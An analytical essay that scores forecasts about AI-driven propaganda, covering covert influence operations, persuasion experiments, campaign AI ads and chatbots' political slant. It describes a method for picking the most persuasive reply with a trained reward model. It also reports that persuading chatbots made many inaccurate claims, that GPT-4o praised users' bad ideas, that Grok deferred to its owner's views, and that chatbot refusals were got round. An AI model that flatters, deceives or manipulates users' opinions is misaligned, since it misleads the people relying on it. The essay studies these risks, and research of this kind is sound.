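The number of accounts or views in an exposed operation is known, but calculating its share also requires the total. To illustrate the scale that the second claim requires, suppose a platform carries 50 million political posts a day. Astroturfers would have to write 2.5 million of them to reach 5%, the lower limit in the test, and 12.5 million to reach 25%.

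OpenAI's February report describes a campaign on behalf of an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its organisers ordered 20 posts a day from each fake account. At that rate, a 5% share would take 125,000 active accounts and a 25% share would take 625,000. The Chinese operation had thousands of accounts, spread over scores of platforms.

An older estimate that Barnes cited suggests the same thing. It put the share of China's social media posts written by party workers, the "50 cent army", at about 0.5%. Their share of political posts must have been higher, but they were a very large workforce operating at home with government support.

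However, the arithmetic doesn't rule the claim out. The test also counts views, and a few large accounts can collect many of them. Fake accounts can boost a real person's post by liking or sharing it, without writing anything. To settle the question, someone would have to take a random sample of political posts and work out which ones AI-run accounts had written or boosted.

Software can't reliably detect AI text. Naushad UzZaman, whose company Blackbird.AI sells tools against disinformation, told Dark Reading that no reliable detector existed and that many accusations against students had been false. Such errors matter most when AI wrote only a small share of the posts. Suppose AI wrote 3% of posts, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the posts people wrote. It will flag about 7.6% of all posts, and people will have written nearly two-thirds of those.

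Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates:

True share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

With the numbers above, the formula gives a true share of 3%. But if the false positive rate could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, the same 7.6% could reflect a true share from about 0.7% to 5.2%, which spans the threshold between a score of 0 and a score of 1. Even a perfect detector would identify only AI text, not astroturfing, because many ordinary people ask a chatbot to tidy up their posts and some astroturfers still write their own.

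The second claim therefore gets "cannot tell". Its difficulty is 4 because it predicted that astroturfing would make up much of the political content on large platforms within three years, which was well above the trend. Predicting only that astroturfing would increase was safe in 2021.

### Telling bots from people

In Barnes's pessimistic world, bots have become very hard to tell from normal users, a state can easily fake a majority opinion, and the best defence is to distrust anyone you haven't met.

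Covert operations have fooled editors with invented authors. A Russian operation placed articles on African news websites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he existed. The photograph used for him also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026) reports that an Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in real outlets under fake journalists' names. The operation used ChatGPT to edit the articles and help pitch them to editors.

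But these were people using a chatbot to pass as other people, not bots. Investigators also caught them, usually through evidence other than the prose. Facebook showed that several of the "African" pages had administrators in Russia. Most of the accounts that attacked Takaichi had appeared within days of one another. Some operators also gave themselves away in their writing. The Burke Institute's website called a German government the "Svetofor coalition", from the Russian word for a traffic light. Another operator told ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. Someone then removed the remaining dashes from an article so carelessly that the sentences no longer made sense.

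Language models have made it hard for a reader who has only the text to recognize covert propaganda, though it is much easier for a platform with data on accounts. The other half of Barnes's description, that states can easily fake a majority, doesn't match the exposed campaigns, most of which attracted little attention. The description scores 1 because only one of its two halves held up.

### How far the exposed operations spread

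OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. A 1 means the material stayed on one platform and did not spread. A 3 means it reached several communities on several platforms, and a 4 means it reached mainstream media.

| Reported | Operation | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | China: smears against Takaichi | At most 4 views per video on YouTube and 108 per image on Pixiv, an art-sharing site |
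| February 2026 | Russia: posts written for Rybar and other accounts | From 57 to more than 150,000 views per tweet in one batch; top of level 3 |
| February 2026 | Russia: articles for African news sites | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers, but articles on mainstream sites; low level 4 |
| June 2026 | China: two campaigns on data centres and tariffs | Little or no engagement; level 1 |
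| August 2026 | Russia: International Burke Institute | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each; low level 3 |
| October 2026 | Russia: Social Research Center; Iran: fake journalists | One at level 4 and one at level 5 |

The Rybar tweets help explain why more output has not meant more influence. An operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six accounts posted one each. The most popular came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular from an account with 827. The same model had written both in the same minute, so the difference in popularity came mostly from the audience each account already had. This is only one batch, but it fits the other cases. Language models made text nearly free, but these operators lacked an audience. Followers or a newspaper's readers still take time, money or deception to acquire.

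In one of the first cases, analysts at the security company Recorded Future told CyberScoop that they saw at most a handful of views on each post promoting articles from Doppelganger, a Russian network that appeared to be using AI. Microsoft, however, had found that AI-generated images in Chinese propaganda attracted more engagement from real users than earlier material.

The October 2026 cases suggest that operators are learning. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that these were the first campaigns OpenAI considered high-impact. In both, the operators relied on the credibility of real institutions instead of trying to build an audience of fake accounts. This is closer to old-fashioned espionage than to the mass astroturfing in *What 2026 looks like*.

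The third claim is about the effect of covert material, not its reach. To measure that effect in an election, researchers would need to know who saw the material, find similar people who didn't, and compare how the two groups' opinions changed. A study would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in support for a candidate. The effect on the whole vote would be smaller still. If 5% of voters saw the material and it moved them by two points on average, the total would shift by a tenth of a point. That could decide a very close race, but ordinary polls couldn't detect it.

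Influence campaigns are also hard to score when their aims extend beyond one election, as some may have in the 2026 American midterms. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites people familiar with US intelligence who said that Russia had been more aggressive than China or Iran. Russian operators tried to discredit members of Congress who supported Ukraine, Chinese operators picked races that mattered for relations with China, and Iranian operators attacked trust in elections generally. A campaign against aid to Ukraine may be meant to work over years and across many races, so no single election result can show whether it succeeded.

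### Operations that nobody has found

All of this evidence comes from operations that were caught. Perhaps the more competent ones are still running undetected. If so, the low view counts come from incompetent propagandists and are little guide to what competent ones can achieve.

The objection has some support. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and those updates revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). The Chinese campaign against Takaichi ran on models that OpenAI couldn't monitor, and OpenAI learned of it only because someone asked ChatGPT to polish a report. Exposure doesn't always end an operation. *Operation “Stop News”* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a Russian group that had resumed work after OpenAI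 exposed it a year earlier, and was now also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

No one can estimate the hidden total from the published cases either. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it chose its cases because they were notable or new, and that they aren't typical. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects. The US government is also looking less hard for covert propaganda than it was. Drozdiak reports that the Trump administration dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and a similar centre under the director of national intelligence, on the grounds that they curtailed free speech.

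Larger operations are harder to hide. Any operation has to show its messages to the people it wants to persuade, even if it conceals who is behind them. An operation that supplied a quarter of the political posts on a platform would leave hundreds of thousands of accounts in the company's records, with creation dates, log-in locations and patterns of sharing. Platforms do act on such data. According to the Chinese user, they took only days to remove almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi.

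A big operation also employs more people who might talk. Suppose each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking something that reaches the public. With 500 employees, the chance of at least one leak in three years is about 78%. With ten employees it is 3%. If you initially thought there was a 50% chance that an operation existed, three years without a leak should lower your estimate to about 18% for the large one, but only to 49% for the small one. The 0.1% is invented, and for Chinese police officers it may be much too high. But the difference between large and small operations remains at any plausible rate.

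This protection may be weakening. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told Drozdiak that the real concern was AI agents that can run a campaign from reconnaissance to distribution. Ten people with agents might do what now takes hundreds, leaving far fewer people who could leak. Such a team would still need accounts, so the platforms' data would become more important as evidence.

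Operations that come to light by accident are the best check on the objection, because nobody found them by noticing clumsy posts. The few known cases give mixed evidence. The campaign against Takaichi had almost no audience, though the same office's harassment of individual dissidents may have done real harm. The Russian and Iranian campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had gone further than anything it had reported before. So hidden operations can be more successful than the exposed ones, but the known examples succeeded by placing articles and building false institutions, not by flooding social media.

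The lack of evidence is fairly strong evidence against the second claim. Astroturfing on the scale Kokotajlo described would be hard to hide from platforms and from its own staff, and if someone measures the share for 2024, a 0 is more likely than a 2. The third claim is harder to dismiss, because a few well-placed articles or a small shift in a close election could matter without leaving much of a trace, and view counts can't rule that out.

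## Scoring the claims about persuasion in political campaigns

Covert operators struggle to find an audience, but election campaigns can reach voters through television, text messages and canvassers. AI could help campaigns persuade more of the voters they reach, as it does in *What 2026 looks like*. Researchers have since shown that newer chatbots persuade better than older ones, and that training a model on measured changes in people's opinions can make it more persuasive. There is much less evidence that campaigns use such training.

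| No. | Claim | Outcome | Difficulty | Did AI cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The first major use of AI persuasion is to reduce vaccine hesitancy | Cannot tell | 4 | |
| 7 | Developers train some models to shift opinion, using poll results as the reward | Cannot tell | 3 | |
| 8 | Political campaigns do "a lot" of AI message-writing and testing for effect on opinion | 1 | 4 | Partly |
| 9 | AI propaganda grows more powerful, surprisingly fast | 2 | 3 | Yes |
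| | By about 2025, content made with the newest AI tools has twice the persuasion effect of similar content from 2020 | 0 | 4 | |

The last row comes from Kokotajlo's comment under Barnes's essay about a world without charming chatbots. He didn't say how likely that world was, so the row doesn't count towards the totals.

### Training a model on opinion change

A publisher who tests headlines gets results within minutes, because every reader either clicks or doesn't. A change of opinion leaves no such trace, so a developer who wants to train on it has to ask people what they think, twice. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which appeared in *Science*, did this in five steps:

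1. A participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. The participant discussed the statement with a language model that had instructions to argue for it.
3. The participant rated the statement again.
4. From many such conversations, the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict how far a given reply would move a person at that point in the conversation.
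5. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

The software sends the reply *y* with the highest *r*(*h*, *y*), where *h* is the conversation so far and *r* is the reward model's prediction.

The reward model learned from 56,283 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It needs a lot of data because each conversation gives only one measured change for several replies, and people's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the wording. The method raised the effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of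 the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference.

This experiment used the survey results to train only the reward model, which chose among replies that the persuading model had already written. A developer could also train the persuading model itself to write high-scoring replies. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) warned that this might produce arguments that exploit weaknesses in people's judgement in ways the developers couldn't follow. Kokotajlo's forecast covers both methods, since his propagandists use the audience's reaction to "pick and craft content".

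The seventh claim requires a campaign, company or state to have done this outside research by the end of 2024. The *Science* experiments only began that December, so even the researchers are very unlikely to have had a trained reward model by the deadline. But cost would not have stopped a presidential campaign. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that a campaign could get someone to talk to a chatbot for about $2.39 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. At that price, 56,283 conversations would cost about $135,000. A few engineers could do the work, and a campaign that gained an advantage this way would have every reason to keep it secret, so the verdict is "cannot tell".

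The difficulty score is 3 because campaigns were already using half of the method: they ran experiments to measure how their messages changed opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study of a large archive of these experiments. Kokotajlo's forecast added the step of giving the results to a language model.

### How far conversations move people

The *Science* study had 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points in the average condition, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The best combination of model, instructions and training moved them by 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

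The most effective instruction, to supply plenty of facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Information about the participant, such as age, party or initial opinion, added less than a point. This is some evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade mainly by tailoring its arguments to each voter.

However, only 81% of the models' claims across the whole study were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to use facts. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

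People's views shifted less when the subject was a candidate. In a study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a bot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages raised support for the bot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The effect was over 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer voters probably had settled views.

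The researchers found similar effects before elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, bots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects didn't depend on deceiving them about the bot's purpose.

Some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinions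 by 6.9 points, and AI by 5.9 points more.

AI won mainly because it could write more. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater typically took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which were false. The researchers have released only a few example transcripts, partly because someone could use the rest to train persuasion models.

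The effects mostly faded within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI had also increased the amount people gave to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. A campaign that had these conversations in spring would have little of the effect left by November unless it repeated them.

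### Whether AI persuasion is improving

Two experiments by researchers at Yale give a fairly direct comparison over time. In December 2024, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points. A three-minute video of a teacher did just as well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment that put the same question to new participants, using four newer models. The chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, while a video of less than a minute raised it by 13.5.

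The second experiment used better models, but its chatbots also had different instructions and typically wrote 614 words per conversation, up from 258. Even so, the effect grew by half in eight months, which is fast, and the *Science* study found a similar improvement between two versions of GPT-4o. The August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although the researchers believed the two models were about the same size. The ninth claim therefore scores 2.

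A stricter scorer might give it a 1, because the improvement is mostly in conversations, and propaganda usually means posts and articles. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 25,982 participants that tested 720 short messages from 24 models. The leading models were only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones.

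The experiments also gave conflicting results about what makes a chatbot persuasive. When Chen and colleagues reused the instruction to supply facts, it helped Claude slightly but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. So a campaign couldn't assume that the best method from a published study would work with its own model.

### The doubling claim

In his comment, Kokotajlo supposed that by about 2025, "similar-genre content" from the newest AI tools would have twice the effect that media had in 2020. Nobody ran the relevant experiments in 2020, so the best available baseline is material that people made without AI, and the result depends on which material you choose.

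| Baseline | Its effect (points) | AI's effect (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short message written by a person | | | About 1 |
| Video ad on immigration | 13.5 | 20.3 | 1.5 |
| Video ad on the minimum wage | 5.9 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Text chat with an elite debater | 8.3 | 12.9 | 1.6 |
| Text chat with a professional canvasser | 6.9 | 12.8 | 1.9 |
| Text chat with an ordinary person | 4.7 | 12.9 | 2.7 |
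| Political advertising, effect on vote choice | Under 1 | 2 to 3 | Over 2 |

The first row fits the wording of the comment best because it compares written messages with each other. The models of 2024 were about as persuasive as human writers, so there was no doubling. Newer models probably don't change this result much. The *Science* study implies that a single message from GPT-4.5 moved people by about 6.9 points, compared with about 7.2 for one from the older GPT-4o. The claim scores 0 on this reading.

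The other rows mostly compare unlike things. The video ads ran for a minute or less, while the chats took several minutes. The minimum wage figure also depends on a statistical adjustment. The ad's effect was 9.7 points in the original experiment, and the researchers reduced this to 5.9 to match the new participants. With the original figure, the ratio is only 1.4. The last row is the weakest comparison because it compares a controlled experiment with real campaigns, and points on a support scale with a share of votes.

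AI also lets campaigns replace a written message with a conversation, which they could not have afforded to do for millions of voters in 2020. In the *Science* study, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single AI-written message, a big improvement but not a doubling. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages. Someone who ignored the words "similar-genre" and compared chatbots with ordinary people could fairly score the claim 2. Kokotajlo also had recommendation systems in mind, and none of these experiments tested a feed that chooses what people see over months.

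### Why the effect shrinks outside a survey

All these effects were measured in people who had agreed to take a survey and then had the conversation. In an election, a campaign has to get voters to start a conversation. Chen and colleagues tried this with ads on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for talking to a chatbot. The ads reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations (0.9% of those reached) in which the person wrote at least two messages.

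The average effect on everyone a campaign contacts is the share who have the conversation multiplied by the effect on those who do. Here is what that means for a million people who see such an ad:

| Assumption | Conversations | Extra supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to the chatbot, and support rises by 5 points | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.9% talk to it, with the same effect | About 8,800 | About 440 |
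| 0.9% talk to it, and support rises by 0.8 points | About 8,800 | About 70 |

The 5 points are roughly the effect the Yale chatbot still had on the immigration question after five weeks. The 0.8 points are about a third of the 2 to 3 points that Lin and colleagues found for candidates, if we generously assume that a point on their scale equals a point of the vote. Even 70 votes per million could decide an extremely close race, but a campaign would have to pay for a million people to see the ad.

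Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for YouTube ads. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep its full survey effect in the real world, while the ad would keep only 1%. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot, even if the chatbot kept its full effect.

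Openly partisan bots may be even less persuasive, because voters have good reason to think a campaign's own chatbot is politically biased. In the Yale experiment, a chatbot that admitted to being an AI persuaded people as well as one that posed as human. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found in an experiment that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

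The calculation changes if people start the conversations themselves. A campaign has to buy ads to get people to talk to a chatbot, but a company whose chatbot is already popular doesn't.

### What campaigns did

Whether the vaccine claim was right depends partly on what counts as AI. Social networks had long used machine learning to choose which ads people saw, and political campaigns advertised on them well before 2022, so vaccine campaigns weren't first if that counts. If only language models count, a health agency would have had to use GPT-3 or something similar, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. A large campaign of that kind would probably have left public contracts or evaluations, so a score of 0 is more likely than a 2, but the evidence is inconclusive.

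In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which is close to the benign use Kokotajlo imagined. They showed this in an experiment rather than a public campaign, two years after the date in his story.

There is little public evidence about AI message-writing in the 2024 election. Campaigns' experiments show that they tested how messages affected opinion, but not that a language model wrote them. Spending on AI-generated ads is easier to trace. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) puts the total for the 2026 midterms at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent no more than about $62,000 promoting such ads in 2024. That figure wouldn't include emails or scripts a chatbot drafted, so it can't rule out the kind of use Kokotajlo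 described.

By 2026 AI-generated ads were common, and about 90% of them came from Republican-affiliated groups. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose that they used AI.

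Those figures cover how campaigns made their ads, but the forecast was about how they would choose them. A campaign could use AI to create a video and never check whether it changed anyone's mind. It could also have a model pick the most persuasive of 20 scripts and then film the ad with actors, and that ad would not be counted in the $187 million. The total is also what campaigns paid to show the ads, not what they spent on AI.

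The eighth claim scores 1 because campaigns adopted AI to produce messages on a large scale, but two years later than forecast, and nobody has documented that most of them tested how those messages affected opinion. AI was only partly responsible, since campaigns were already running such tests without it.

Text messaging may be the closest match to the forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that campaigns use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, including a case study by the company Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Voters who get a text don't have to click on an ad, but they still have to reply. If 5% replied and the conversation moved their support by 5 points, the average effect on everyone texted would be a quarter of a point. That is nearly six times what the Yale ads would have achieved at their rate of 0.9%, so the reply rate matters at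 least as much as any further improvement in the models.

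## Scoring the claims about what chatbots and feeds tell people

Hundreds of millions of people choose to open ChatGPT or Gemini, so the companies behind them already have an audience that campaigns must pay to reach. *What 2026 looks like* predicted that companies would take advantage of this by training chatbots to bring users round to "better views" and tuning newsfeeds so that users write fewer hateful posts. Companies have often changed their chatbots' political answers under pressure from users, politicians and, in one case, the owner, but no evidence has emerged that they trained chatbots or feeds on changes in the users themselves.

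| No. | Claim | Outcome | Difficulty | Did AI cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Newsfeeds steer users away from writing posts that would merit censorship | 0 | 4 | |
| 11 | Companies reward chatbots partly for bringing users round to "better views" | 0 | 4 | |
| 12 | Companies retrain chatbots after public anger over their political or moral answers | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 13 | Western chatbots settle on a shared account of their feelings and of an unjust system | 0 | 5 | |
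| 14 | Assistants learn to argue for what the user already thinks | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| | AI moderation of posts keeps expanding | 1 | 1 | Partly |
| | Some technology chiefs try to stop their AIs from encouraging higher taxes or regulation | Cannot tell | 4 | |

The last two rows also come from *What 2026 looks like*, but they aren't among the 23 claims and don't count towards the totals.

### Angry users and an angry owner

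In Kokotajlo's story, companies retrain their chatbots after screenshots of offensive answers spread. Something similar happened several times in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, though Musk was often the one offended by its answers.

PolitiFact reports that in February 2025, users discovered that someone had altered Grok's instructions so that it wouldn't name Musk as a spreader of misinformation. In May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a right-wing claim Musk had circulated. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification". According to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*, the company also promised to publish Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation.

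Musk still thought Grok was "parroting legacy media". Over the 4 July weekend, xAI instructed it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok soon told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", as Fortune (2025) reported, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a faulty update to the bot's code and instructions. Soon afterwards a new version, Grok 4, gave the same name when users asked for its surname. xAI said this time that the model had searched the web and found a viral meme calling it "MechaHitler" (The Decoder, 2025). Musk also called one answer "idiotic" because it named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. By the next morning, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, Grok was naming low fertility, one of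 Musk's regular themes.

The New York Times tracked Grok's answers to 41 political questions through these changes. According to FlowingData's summary (2025), more than half had moved to the right by 11 July, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. So xAI could change Grok's politics within days by editing a few lines of instructions, but it couldn't control the direction of every change.

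Grok 4, released that month, looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions about abortion or immigration, but not before answering one about the best type of mango. The Decoder noted that the system prompt contained no instruction to search for his views. xAI said that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model inferred that it should agree with its maker. The company then added an instruction to ignore Musk's stated beliefs.

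The test for the twelfth claim requires examples from at least two companies. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024, after users shared images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and restored the feature months later with a new model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users posted examples of it praising their bad ideas, and said it would change how it trained the model. The claim therefore scores 2. A reader who counts only political opinions expressed in text and doesn't treat system prompt edits as retraining would score it 1. The forecast was easy to make, since Microsoft had shut down its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 over racist posts.

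### Governments write rules for chatbots' opinions

Kokotajlo expected Western companies to respond mainly to offended users, but governments have since put pressure on them too. In July 2025, Donald Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order doesn't regulate what chatbots tell the public, but a company that sells the same model to the government and the public has a reason to adjust it for both.

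A second order, in December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC has since proposed a policy under which a company that distorts its AI's output for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving its customers. The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that no stage of training is purely factual, because developers must always choose which answers they prefer. The New Republic objected that the proposal mentions xAI only once, in a footnote about how companies advertise their accuracy.

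China has gone much further. Since August 2023, its rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system, so a developer can't pass just by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. This is the clearest case of an enforced party line, though the test measures only what chatbots answer, not whether anyone believes them.

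### What tests of political slant measure

In the largest early test of American chatbots, researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left, according to Stanford GSB. Grok came out as the most left-wing, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers.

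Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, repeated the exercise for the Washington Post with newer models and a 30-word limit per answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek's model did so in 70%. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports figures of 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time, and was the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory. OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that few people use its products this way.

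The companies' own tests give more favourable results. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that, among about 500 prompts with varying political slants, emotionally charged ones were the most likely to produce bias. The conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) replied that it had got biased answers to entirely neutral questions, such as which party was more responsible for that year's government shutdown. Anthropic gives a model pairs of opposing political requests and checks whether it helps equally with both. A model can do well on that test and still give left-leaning answers when asked for its opinion.

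The most lopsided results come from an October 2026 test by Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in the midterms and told them to name one candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that, excluding refusals, OpenAI's model chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that each model gave 1,437 answers, including 313 refusals from OpenAI's model and 375 from Grok. With refusals counted, OpenAI's model chose the Democrat about 75% of the time and Grok chose the Republican about 66% of the time.

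| Test | Task | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Help equally with opposing political requests | GPT-5: even-handed on 89% of pairs | Grok 4: 96% |
| Schaul, June 2026 | Answer political questions in 30 words | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | Grok 4.3: 40% |
| Convovo, October 2026 | Name one candidate | GPT-6.1 Sol: 97% Democrats | Grok 4.7: 92% Republicans |

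Part of the disagreement comes from testing different versions, but the task matters too. A forced choice shows which way a model leans but not how strongly, because a model with a slight preference for one party may pick that party every time. A limit of 30 words also leaves little room for a second view. Convovo tested the version that developers build into other products, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, so its result doesn't describe what most users see. But Parikh later got the apps to make similar recommendations with simple tricks, according to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*.

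### Can an owner change a chatbot's politics?

In her interview with Kokotajlo, Collier doubted that companies could give chatbots partisan views. She argued that developers train their models on similar texts, selected for quality, and that this pulls every model towards much the same opinions. A Chinese developer had told her that the Communist Party's line was a crude outer layer on models that otherwise resembled Western ones.

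The evidence from 2025 mostly supports her. Grok was still the most left-wing model in the Stanford and Dartmouth study, despite Musk's complaints. That November, a writer for the conservative outlet PJ Media (2025) showed Grok a California ballot measure that would help Democrats win seats in Congress, and Grok recommended voting yes. Even Arya, which the right-wing network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones in Schaul's test.

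By late 2026 her argument looked weaker. In March, Musk promoted a new version of Grok as "BASED", internet slang for proudly politically incorrect (Miller 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda 2026) compared two versions of Grok on whether abortion should be legal, using a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (always). In February, Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2 when it took a position. By July, Grok 4.3 was giving similar users answers between 3.9 and 4.7, while still agreeing with conservatives. The 92% for Republicans followed in October.

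But that last figure may depend on what Grok finds in web searches as well as on its training. A Christian conservative voter guide turned up in the searches for 39% of the answers, and the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%. Convovo then turned search off, listed the candidates, and asked about each of 479 races three times. Grok refused all three times in 441 of them. Because Convovo made both changes at once, this follow-up can't show that the sources decided Grok's picks. Still, an owner who can't easily retrain a model's opinions might get a similar result by changing the sources it searches.

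Kokotajlo replied to Collier that she was looking for the wrong thing. He said someone who wanted people to vote Republican would give Grok "a very slight tilt" rather than have it talk about white genocide, which backfired. He thought the evidence would show up more in how users changed than in the chatbot's output.

A slight tilt is easier to find than this suggests, because anyone can question a chatbot thousands of times. With about 4,900 independent answers, a researcher would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that favours one party 52% of the time from one that favours it 50%. Timoneda's experiment collected 22,500 answers. It is harder to know how an untilted model would answer, since there is no agreement that a fair chatbot should side with each party half the time.

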